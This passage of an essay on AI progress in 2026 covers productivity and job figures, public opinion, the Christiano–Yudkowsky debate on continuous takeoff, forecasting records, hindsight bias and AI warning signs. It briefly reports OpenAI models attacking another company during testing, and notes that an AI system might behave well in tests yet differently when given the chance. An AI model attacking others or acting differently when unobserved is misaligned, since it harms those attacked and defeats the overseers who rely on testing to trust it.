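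The seven hours overstate the gain, because 46 per cent of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI.

Suppose a project takes six months at a desk and six in a laboratory. If AI makes the desk work three times as fast, the project takes eight months instead of twelve. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would still take six months. When desk work is three times as fast, the scientist also has new ideas three times as fast but can't test them any faster, so a backlog builds up.

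A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, while a prediction about a protein has to be tested in a living system. Mathematicians didn't have to adopt AI for it to change their field, because OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models themselves and published the proofs. Programmers can also test code immediately, and the companies that build AI write a lot of code, so they were the first to use their own models for it.

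Human understanding is now a bottleneck even in mathematics. When OpenAI's October results appeared, hardly anyone had understood any of the proofs, and Aaronson thinks understanding them may take years. If so, mathematicians suddenly learned which statements are true but will only gradually learn why.

Other scientists seem to use AI mostly for desk work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's use. Yet 98 per cent of those who also answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study comes from OpenAI, and its subjects had all enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so their optimism isn't surprising.

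### Two explanations for not feeling much

Many people feel little change, perhaps because they adapt to new AI capabilities and come to see them as normal. Altman partly assumes this when he predicts a gentle takeoff.

The other is that, outside a few fields, not much has changed yet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate the argument of an earlier essay that a long causal chain separates a gain in AI's abilities from its effect on society. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They don't consider AI mundane or its effects predictable, and they point out that AI companions and the delusions some people develop while talking to chatbots surprised most observers.

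The two explanations lead to different expectations.

| | If people reset their baseline | If diffusion is slow |
|---|---|---|
| National output and jobs | Large changes that people overlook | Little change so far |
| People whose work AI has transformed | They soon stop noticing | They report a large change |
| People who use AI a little | They underestimate its effect on them | They are right to report little effect |
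| People returning after an absence | The change strikes them everywhere | It strikes them only where adoption was fast |

The accounts from mathematics and software mostly fit slow diffusion. People in the fields that changed most say emphatically that their fields have changed. Clark's surprise on returning to Anthropic fits either explanation, because adoption there was fast. The wedding guests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the newsletter's writer compared their lives with his own work, not with their lives a few years earlier.

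Some of the survey answers suggest that people underestimate AI's effect on them. Among the users in Rainie and Anderson's survey, 39 per cent said they were growing too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. At least 65 per cent of adults are users, so that is about a quarter of all adults or more. Only 18 per cent said AI heavily influenced their routine. The two questions differ, and a person can rely on a chatbot for answers without changing their routine. But the gap is what one would expect if some people had stopped counting AI as an influence.

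Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological. This makes it hard to refute, but some events of 2026 fit it badly. OpenAI's models attacked another company during testing, before deployment. The mathematical proofs changed a profession without going through the usual steps of adoption. AI might also shorten those steps. Much of the delay in adopting a technology comes from work people have to do, such as rewriting software and redesigning procedures, and unlike earlier technologies such as the electric motor, AI can increasingly do that work itself.

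### Output, productivity and jobs in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026) that the government had revised the figure upwards because of consumer spending and business investment driven by AI. That is fast growth for a rich country, but it doesn't show that AI has changed how people work, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not its computers ever make anyone more productive.

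Productivity is a better test. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That is about the rate that encouraged David in 2000, and well below the 5.6 per cent a year that American factories achieved in the 1920s.

It also suggests that few workers gain as much from AI as scientists say they do. Seven hours is 17.5 per cent of a 40-hour week. If the 28 per cent of employees who use AI weekly all saved that much and used the time equally well, output per hour across the economy would rise by about 5 per cent. Over the three years from 2023, that would be more than 1.5 percentage points a year, leaving about half a point for all other sources of growth. Most workers must therefore save much less time, or the time they save does not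 turn into measured output. The national figures also miss some benefits. More than half of ChatGPT users turn to it only for personal matters, and a better free answer to a medical question adds nothing to output per hour.

Employment gives a stronger hint of change. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers name AI as a possible cause. But the decline started only a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, when few companies could have replaced anyone with it. Heavy hiring during the pandemic and the later rise in interest rates may also have contributed. AI may explain more of the recent gap than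 of the early one, but a national total can't separate its effect from other causes.

Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of national income in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026). 2026 is on course to be the first year in which the share is below half since records began in 1929. Replacing workers with machines would lower labour's share, but it had been falling slowly for decades before chatbots existed.

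Taken together, the figures support slow diffusion, since they show no enormous rise in productivity that people could have overlooked. The missing white-collar jobs are different because they came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. People in an office know when a colleague is laid off, but they see no change when someone isn't hired, and a graduate looking for work doesn't know which job would have existed without AI. If AI is responsible, many people have missed a real effect without ever having a baseline to reset.

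Young people may be noticing the change. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that about half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI and that concern among young adults is rising. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) finds that young adults are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for them personally. About two in three employers told Gallup that AI has changed what they want from entry-level hires (Marken and Ash, 2026, *AI Is Changing Hiring, but Human Skills Still Valued Most*). These findings don't prove that AI took the jobs, and young adults may be repeating what they read, but they are the group most exposed to a fall in hiring.

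### Public alarm

The public has kept paying attention to AI, though Lovely feared it would stop. About eight in ten American adults say it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and data centres became a prominent issue in major races before the November 2026 elections (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again urged a pause in its development (Newsweek, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, December 2026).

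The polls are strong evidence that people do notice AI. They are better evidence than the speeches of Southey or Lord Liverpool, because the polls sampled the whole population and not just people with something dramatic to say. But people can notice an issue without giving it priority. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

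People also seem calmer about the AI they use than about AI in general. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 69 per cent of adults expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. Yet only 13 per cent of users often felt anxious when thinking about AI and 7 per cent often felt obsolete, while 45 per cent often felt curious. A voter can find a chatbot useful, feel that little in her own life has changed, and still oppose the data centre at the edge of town. She has noticed the building and the electricity bill, but is much less likely to have noticed that the chatbot can now answer most of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam.

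## Forecasters' judgments about the continuity of AI progress

Forecasters who follow AI closely see the test scores that most voters miss, but they disagree about whether AI advances smoothly or in jumps. Those who expect smooth progress can hope to see a weak version of each dangerous ability some years before the strong one, but those who expect jumps can't count on this.

The best-known argument about whether AI progress will be continuous took place in September 2021 on the chat service Discord. Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of slow takeoff, defended continuity against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) who has long warned that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. MIRI published the transcripts that November, first Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) and then Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021). The AI forecaster Ajeya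 Cotra joined them in the second.

### Smaller versions before larger ones

Christiano's argument is mostly economic. A slightly worse version of a system is usually easier to build, so if it is nearly as valuable, somebody will build it first. If a company can raise money today for an AI that could take over the world, then six months ago it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could merely transform it. Christiano accepts that big jumps happen, but mainly in areas where few people work, because once an industry spends billions on a problem, its researchers have already found the easy gains.

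Yudkowsky accepts that weaker versions of transformative AI will come first, but denies that they must have weaker versions of its effects. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he points out that chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but don't build spaceships. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. A nearly critical nuclear pile did precede the first critical one, but only by about an hour. He also expects regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so world output could stay on trend until an AI no longer needs anyone's permission.

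Cotra stated the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky more exactly, in terms of how long an AI would need to improve itself, without human help, until it was far beyond human ability. The systems of 2021 could never have done this. Christiano thought the first AI that could do it would need a long time, and that the time needed would then shrink, perhaps by half each year. If the first such AI needed 16 years, it would be four more years before any AI could do it in one. Yudkowsky thought the first AI that could do it might need only a short time.

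Nobody could measure this in 2021, so much of the argument was about the past.

### Trend lines drawn afterwards

Yudkowsky objects to Christiano's method because "trend lines permit anything". After a sudden takeoff, he says, any survivors would fit a curve to some chart, including the chart's last three years, and conclude that nothing had departed from the trend. He thinks people did this with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

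His best example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who extrapolated the price of computing power in a 1988 book. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to have enough computing power for a humanlike machine before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to have as much by 2030. His curve for computing power held up well, but it gave two dates for humanlike AI, and people later quoted the second. Christiano and Cotra thought Moravec had meant the second all along, and the book does mention human equivalence in 40 years. Still, accurate quotations could have made him look like a failed forecaster to a reader in 2011, and are likely to make him look impressive to a reader in 2026.

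Christiano had a good answer about Go, based on a graph of progress from 2014 that was therefore not drawn to fit AlphaGo. It showed programs improving by about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is roughly the gap between neighbouring amateur ranks. He explains in Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky that the first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, which is close to the trend. A later version gained about eight more stones, which he estimated was five or six years ahead of the trend.

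Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the measure because they made the history look regular, and he asked about Elo, the usual rating for players. Christiano recalculated using Elo. The later version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and earlier progress had been about 200 points a year, so programs had made 16 years' progress in five. That put the later version 11 years ahead of the trend, which Christiano adjusted to about ten. The trend line had been drawn honestly and in advance, but his estimate of the jump nearly doubled within an afternoon because he had not decided beforehand how to measure a departure from the trend.

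Yudkowsky's case depends on hindsight too. He says that AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and the protein program AlphaFold 2 refuted people who expected smooth progress, but he picked these examples after they had succeeded. He concedes that he could not have said in 2015 that Go would break its trend. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of prediction, gave AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance against Lee, and he did not disagree with them at the time. Anyone who searches all of technology for surprises, or for smooth curves, will find some. People can always fit a line afterwards, whether progress is smooth or jumpy, which is a reason to distrust such lines but is not evidence for jumps.

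A fair test would involve listing many trends in advance, defining how large a departure counts as a break, and then counting the breaks. Cotra suggested a similar test using a basket of AI benchmarks. Christiano offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky was interested in a portfolio but did not expect to know which trends would break, and he doubted that his view differed much from a superforecaster's until close to the end. His position is coherent, but it leaves little to test before that point.

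Christiano and Yudkowsky did soon record forecasts on one question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky more than 16 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had thought this at least twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. But the result is mainly evidence about the speed of progress rather than its continuity, since a fast, smooth trend would also have produced a gold medal by 2025.

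Christiano also guessed that income from Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, annual doubling would give only $320 million in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion for Claude Code, Anthropic's rival product, which is about three doublings more. Christiano's forecast was therefore too slow. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two, so he can't claim much credit either.

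### AI Impacts' search for past jumps

Christiano could also cite a systematic study by AI Impacts, which examined 38 technological trends, including the size of ships, the length of bridges and the time needed to cross the Atlantic. The researchers found ten sudden jumps that each clearly amounted to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate.

The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps and counted the jumps rather than the trends that had one, so ten out of 38 is not a base rate of about a quarter. The forecaster Nuño Sempere estimated the frequency of discontinuities across technologies in general at about 24 per cent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued for a much lower figure for AI, perhaps 5 per cent. Neither estimate is conclusive, but both are too high to dismiss jumps as unheard of.

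Several of the ten events were less important than a jump equal to a century of progress would suggest. In 1918 the German army's Paris Gun fired shells more than 40 kilometres into the air, about six times as high as anything people had launched before, but it was a poor weapon. A technology can leap ahead on one feature more easily than in overall usefulness. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a year later, broke the trend in crossing times because even an early aeroplane was much faster than a ship. Aircraft had been gaining range for years, but this had no effect on the crossing record until one could fly the whole way.

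The first nuclear weapons are also on the list, and they are harder to explain away. Christiano calls them the outer limit of what he finds plausible for AI. He notes that the United States already accounted for more than a third of the world's munitions spending when it built them. Yudkowsky replies that even the atomic bomb could surely be made to look like business as usual on some graph, such as one of destruction per dollar spent by the whole industry.

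In a sequel by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger of MIRI questions whether such a record is relevant. He argues that an undiscovered algorithm that reasons like a scientist on modest hardware either exists or doesn't, and the history of bridges has no effect on that. This is right, but nobody knows whether the algorithm exists, and a base rate is useful when we don't know. Shah adds that physicists had a specific reason to expect a jump from nuclear weapons, which relied on new physics, and he sees no equally specific reason to expect one in AI. By AI Impacts' measure, even AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program often cited as a breakthrough, was not a large discontinuity.

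### What forecasters expected and what happened

Forecasts with dates on them avoid some of these problems. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd made some of the predictions himself in August 2025, for a forecasting panel on which he was more bullish than most.

| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
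|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
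| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97 per cent only in 2030. He gave a 7 per cent chance of a major mathematical solution by the end of 2027, partly because he thought solving hard problems with known answers would be quite different from finding new ideas. By his account, company leaders made the best forecasts, and someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

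Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effect on the economy, which fits the slow diffusion described in the previous section. Todd and most others expected little effect on output and employment by now, and he thinks they were right.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a more favourable assessment, finding that the median forecast in one survey was mostly close. The forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the outcome was 40.7. The one clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where forecasters expected 62 per cent and AI scored 82. Expectations also depended a great deal on who was asked. This group expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, expected for a year later.

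There is a similar disagreement about ChatGPT. Journalists called it shocking, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares it with the forecasts of 352 AI experts surveyed six years earlier and concludes that the forecasts were about right across 32 milestones. The blog Planned Obsolescence concludes that language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. The two conclusions may be compatible, because the forecasts could be about right on average and still be badly wrong about language.

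Whether FrontierMath scores broke their trend in 2026 depends on the starting score and the unit of progress, both of which are easy to choose after seeing the results. According to Epoch AI, the score before the 2025 forecasts was 2 per cent, or 24 per cent counting OpenAI's o3 model. One can measure progress in percentage points or in odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. Odds suit a score that can't go above 100 per cent. The table gives average monthly progress, calculated from Epoch AI's and Todd's figures.

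| Measure | 2025, starting from 2% | 2025, starting from 24% | January–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points per month | 3.2 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| Growth in odds per month | 34% | 7% | 42% |

Progress sped up only a little if it is measured in odds from a starting point of 2 per cent, but at least fourfold on either measure if the starting point is 24 per cent. An honest graph can show either result. Todd says he made a mistake of this kind in early 2025, when he did not realise that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is the same size on a logarithmic curve as one from 10 to 20.

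### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes dated updates to its forecasts. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident.

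Less than three months later they changed their dates a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 an AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers, unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of this before 2029. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, the organisation that times AI systems on software tasks, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. But it would not have been surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and at 1.3 the case for such a large revision would be much weaker.

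If a company's pace of progress doubled, after a year it would be one year ahead of its old trend. This would be a change of slope rather than a discontinuity, because the extra progress would build up over the whole year. But if the faster pace lasted, someone who measured progress once a decade would see a ten-year jump, while someone who measured it every week would find only one extra week of progress each time. Sparse records can therefore make a change of slope look like a discontinuity, which is a problem for any study of old technologies.

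METR's estimate doesn't clearly favour either Christiano or Yudkowsky. Christiano said in 2021 that he expected "a somewhat rapid change in derivative", or slope, around the point where AI starts contributing more to progress than humans do. He also said that a big break in the relation between a model's size and its performance would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The estimate concerns the pace of progress over time at one company, so it doesn't show whether that relation has broken.

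For most purposes, how much progress speeds up matters more than whether it is called continuous. If the pace were twice the old rate in one year, four times in the next and eight times in the third, those three years would bring 14 years of progress at the old rate without a jump in any of them. A government that waited for a discontinuity before acting would do nothing during that time.

### Reacting too little and too much

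Todd's forecasts were too slow partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often settled halfway between the old trend and the new one. Cade Massey and George Wu studied this kind of problem in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005). Participants watched a series of red and blue balls, drawn at first from a mostly red bin, and judged the probability that the source had switched to a mostly blue bin. Massey and Wu told them how likely a switch was at each step and how different the two bins were.

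The mix of colours in the bins and the chance of a switch should both strongly affect what people infer from a ball. Suppose one bin is 90 per cent red, the other is 90 per cent blue, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a switch from the red bin to the blue one before each ball. If the first ball is blue, the probability that a switch has happened is 69 per cent. If the bins are only 60 per cent red and 60 per cent blue, and the chance of a switch is 2 per cent, a blue first ball should raise that probability only to 3 per cent. People responded to the colour of the balls but paid too little attention to the mix in the bins and the chance of a switch. They therefore reacted too little when switches were common and signals clear, and too much when switches were rare and signals noisy.

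It is hard for AI forecasters to tell whether changes of pace are common and test scores are good signals. If so, Todd's compromise was an underreaction. The AI Futures Project risked overreacting, because it relied on METR's very imprecise estimate of Anthropic's pace. Moving its forecast dates earlier seems right, but moving them so far on that one estimate has less support.

### How hindsight protects a theory

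Even a forecaster who weighs evidence well can misremember what he expected. *Superforecasting* (2015), by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, describes a test of this. In 1988 Tetlock asked experts how likely the Communist Party was to lose its monopoly on power in the Soviet Union within five years. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he asked them to recall their answers. On average they remembered a figure 31 percentage points too high, and one who had said 20 per cent remembered saying 70. This was a single, very dramatic event, so the size of the error may not be typical, but the experts' knowledge evidently did not prevent it.

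An invented example shows how such errors affect a judgment about continuity. A forecaster is 80 per cent confident that AI progress is gradual and gives 20 per cent to a theory that it is accelerating. The gradual theory gave some event a 5 per cent chance and the accelerating theory gave it 40 per cent. The event happens. The probability that progress is gradual should now be

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 33 per cent

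If hindsight multiplies the remembered odds of an event by 1.96, the average in Fischhoff's experiments, people would remember a 5 per cent chance as about 9 per cent and a 40 per cent chance as about 57 per cent.

| Memory of the forecasts | Gradual theory gave | Accelerating theory gave | Probability that progress is gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 40% | 33% |
| Both inflated | 9% | 57% | 40% |
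| Only the gradual theory's inflated | 9% | 40% | 48% |
| Only the accelerating theory's inflated | 5% | 57% | 26% |

Hindsight does modest harm when it inflates both forecasts, because the conclusion depends on the ratio between them, and more harm when it inflates only one. A believer in gradual progress who has just thought of a gradual explanation for the event may feel that his theory predicted it all along. He then ends up at 48 per cent, close to undecided, when he should be fairly sure he was wrong. A believer in acceleration can make the opposite mistake. Fischhoff didn't measure whether people inflate the forecasts of their own theory more than those of its rivals, so the third and fourth rows illustrate a possible error and don't show how common it is.

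More evidence shrinks the error. After a second event of the same kind, independent of the first, the correct probability is 6 per cent, while the believer in gradual progress puts it at 18 per cent. After a third, the figures are 1 and 5 per cent. His estimate eventually approaches the correct one, but it lags behind, and Lifland and colleagues' dates would leave him little time to catch up.

### Developments nobody had listed

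The example assumes that the forecaster had considered the event beforehand, but often nobody has. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Gloor (2024) describes several developments that he missed and felt he could have foreseen. He had not expected ChatGPT to change public opinion about AI risk so abruptly. Early discussions of that risk also dealt at length with whether a powerful AI could escape onto the internet, and he recalls nobody pointing out that companies might connect their systems to it themselves, one useful product at a time.

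Gloor admits that this may be hindsight bias. Blaming oneself for missing something assumes that it was foreseeable, and almost everything looks foreseeable in hindsight. He thinks something like ChatGPT became foreseeable, at least as a possibility, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that it would be unfair to expect anyone to have described it much earlier. Without notes from that time, there is no way to check.

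Gloor thinks he forecast one number and assumed the rest of the world would stay the same. During the Covid pandemic, he overestimated the difference lockdowns would make because he imagined that, without them, people would go to restaurants as usual while hospitals filled up and their friends fell ill. A forecast of AI ability can have the same flaw if it describes a much more capable system in an otherwise unchanged society. Gloor suggests writing out detailed scenarios and checking them for inconsistencies. Forecasters can do this before the outcome is known, although a detailed scenario can also make one future seem more likely than it is.

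### Remedies and the evidence for them

The simplest remedy is to write forecasts down with a date and a probability. Tetlock could measure his experts' errors only because he had kept their original answers. In *Predicting the Past* (2025), Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock, urge historians to write down what they expect an archive's documents to show, how confident they are, and why, before they open it. They recommend this partly as a defence against hindsight bias, but they don't test whether it works. In the 2026 survey by Blank and others, scientists who had registered their predictions were no less inclined to see their results as expected. People may therefore not feel that they were surprised, even when a record proves they were.

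AI forecasting has few such records. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can tell which methods work. This may soon improve. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, which would take a team of superforecasters weeks and cost thousands of dollars. Someone could have an AI forecast hundreds of trends every month and record its answers. Asking an AI today what it would have predicted in 2020 is much less useful, since it has probably read about what happened next.

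It also helps to decide in advance which trend to use and how to measure departures from it. For FrontierMath, that would have meant deciding at the beginning of 2025 whether to start from 2 or 24 per cent, and whether to measure change in percentage points or odds. For Go, it would have meant deciding whether to count the first AlphaGo or its successor. Agreeing on a set of such trends would stop either side from choosing its examples later. The evidence for this remedy is indirect, because nobody seems to have tested whether forecasters who fix the rules first judge continuity better. It comes from how much the answers change when people make these choices afterwards.

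Listing other ways things could have gone has the best experimental support, including the study of doctors who had to give a reason for each competing diagnosis. Gill and colleagues recommend a related technique, in which a person makes an estimate, considers why it might be wrong, and then revisits the question with different assumptions or data. The alternatives should be few and realistic. Todd's article has a good one for anyone who now feels that 94 per cent on FrontierMath was bound to happen. In early 2025 the faster trend was about a year old, and it could have slowed again.

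## Recognising warning signs from AI

A forecaster who correctly sees danger coming still has to persuade others to act. Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no event would make this easy. Whatever sign appeared, some respected scientist could explain it away, so people who treated advanced AI as near would risk looking foolish until it had arrived.

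### The smoke-filled room

The argument starts from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let white smoke into a room through a vent while students filled in questionnaires. Of the students who sat alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke within four minutes, according to CNM's social psychology textbook. When three students sat together, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, although the smoke eventually filled the room. In another version, each student sat with two actors told to look unconcerned, and only 10 per cent of the students responded.

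If three students had each had an independent 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would have reported it in 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³). The actual figure was 38 per cent, the rate expected if each student's chance had been about 14 per cent. Eight groups is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce so large a gap.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking panicky, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by making it acceptable to leave. Most alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, that each student saw the others sitting calmly and concluded the smoke was probably harmless. If so, the students needed better evidence of danger rather than permission to leave.

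Later research suggests that clear evidence does help. According to CNM's summary, *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) analysed over 105 studies of whether people help in an emergency. People helped less when others were present, but the difference was smaller when the need was obvious. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) examined street-camera footage from three countries and found that someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were there. The findings are compatible. If a lone bystander has a 50 per cent chance of helping and each member of a crowd of ten has a 20 per cent chance, somebody in the crowd will still help 89 per cent of the time.

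### Why the signs stay arguable

Experts tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard their own work feels. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one. Yudkowsky chose these examples because they were so wrong. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but argues that the confidence feels the same either way. Work on the most advanced AI will also always feel difficult to the people doing it, because companies pay them to work on hard problems.

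AI's achievements are ambiguous warning signs too. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned more about chess than about progress in AI, because chess turned out to need less general intelligence than many had thought. The first impressive tasks AI masters will tend to be those whose difficulty people most overestimated. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, art and driving among the achievements people once proposed as signs of imminent human-level AI. AI has since managed them all, and none produced widespread agreement that human-level AI was near.

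Embarrassment is less of an obstacle today than this argument implies. The heads of leading AI companies openly discuss superhuman AI, and most American adults think AI is developing too fast. Yudkowsky allowed that the signs might become blatant "very soon before the end", so someone who expects superhuman AI in 2027 can still say he was right. His prediction that people would not agree on what to do has held up better.

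### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), writing for AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but doubts that they need an alarm. Real fire alarms do not reliably get groups to act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the people who sat with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then readily followed a person in a vest. Grace guesses that alarms mostly help by waking people who are asleep or alerting those who haven't seen the smoke.

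Societies have also responded to dangers without any single alarming event. In the 1970s a few scientists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread until researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss precautions, which some scientists opposed throughout. Small groups were investigating damage to the ozone layer before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences helped bring about national bans on the chemicals responsible. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same way, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk embarrassment by voicing concern, which makes it easier for others to do the same.

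These examples show that gradual concern can work, but they are mostly cases in which it did. Dangers that people discussed for years and then ignored are harder to collect. The process also takes time, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, there may not be much left. Grace concedes that the process doesn't look "obviously up to the challenge". The disagreement with Yudkowsky therefore depends largely on how long the evidence stays ambiguous.

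Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides beforehand how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rings. People can write such a rule, and later obey it, without looking frightened.

### Signals at Pearl Harbor

After a disaster, officials usually find that somebody had a warning. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the warnings before Japan's December 1941 attack in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She thought the United States had never had such a complete intelligence picture of an enemy, but "After the event, of course, a signal is always clear", as the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study* quotes her. Before the attack, other reports had pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines as targets. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* adds that earlier false alarms had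 made America less alert.

Knowing the outcome can even reverse how people interpret a sign. Fischhoff (1974), in *Hindsight*, describes a convicted murderer named Bowles, a model prisoner in Oregon who received an overnight pass and fled. A newspaper then wrote that his record, "as we read it now", showed he could not be trusted. If he had returned, the same good behaviour would have looked like evidence of reform. An AI system's good behaviour in tests is similarly hard to interpret, because it is consistent with both a safe system and one that behaves differently when it has the chance.

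The navy blamed Admiral Kimmel, its commander at Pearl Harbor. Fischhoff argues that the navy needed better admirals if Kimmel could have seen the attack coming, but needed to spend more on preparing for surprises if the danger became obvious only afterwards. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's advice that, since nothing can provide certainty, "our plans must work without it".

He also suggests a way to check whether someone really missed a clear sign. An investigator could disguise the Bowles file, send it to other prison wardens, and ask whether they would have issued the pass. Companies could do the same with AI incidents by giving outside experts the information available at the time, without saying which incidents turned out to be serious.

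### Accepting misconduct in small steps

Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked whether people overlook wrongdoing that grows slowly. They showed 76 participants pictures of jars that each held about $10 in pennies, along with an estimate of the amount in each jar. To approve an estimate, a participant had to sign a statement that it was within 10 per cent of the true amount. Participants earned 4 per cent of each estimate they approved. However, each approval had a one in ten chance of being checked, and they faced a $5 penalty if the estimate was off by more than 10 per cent.

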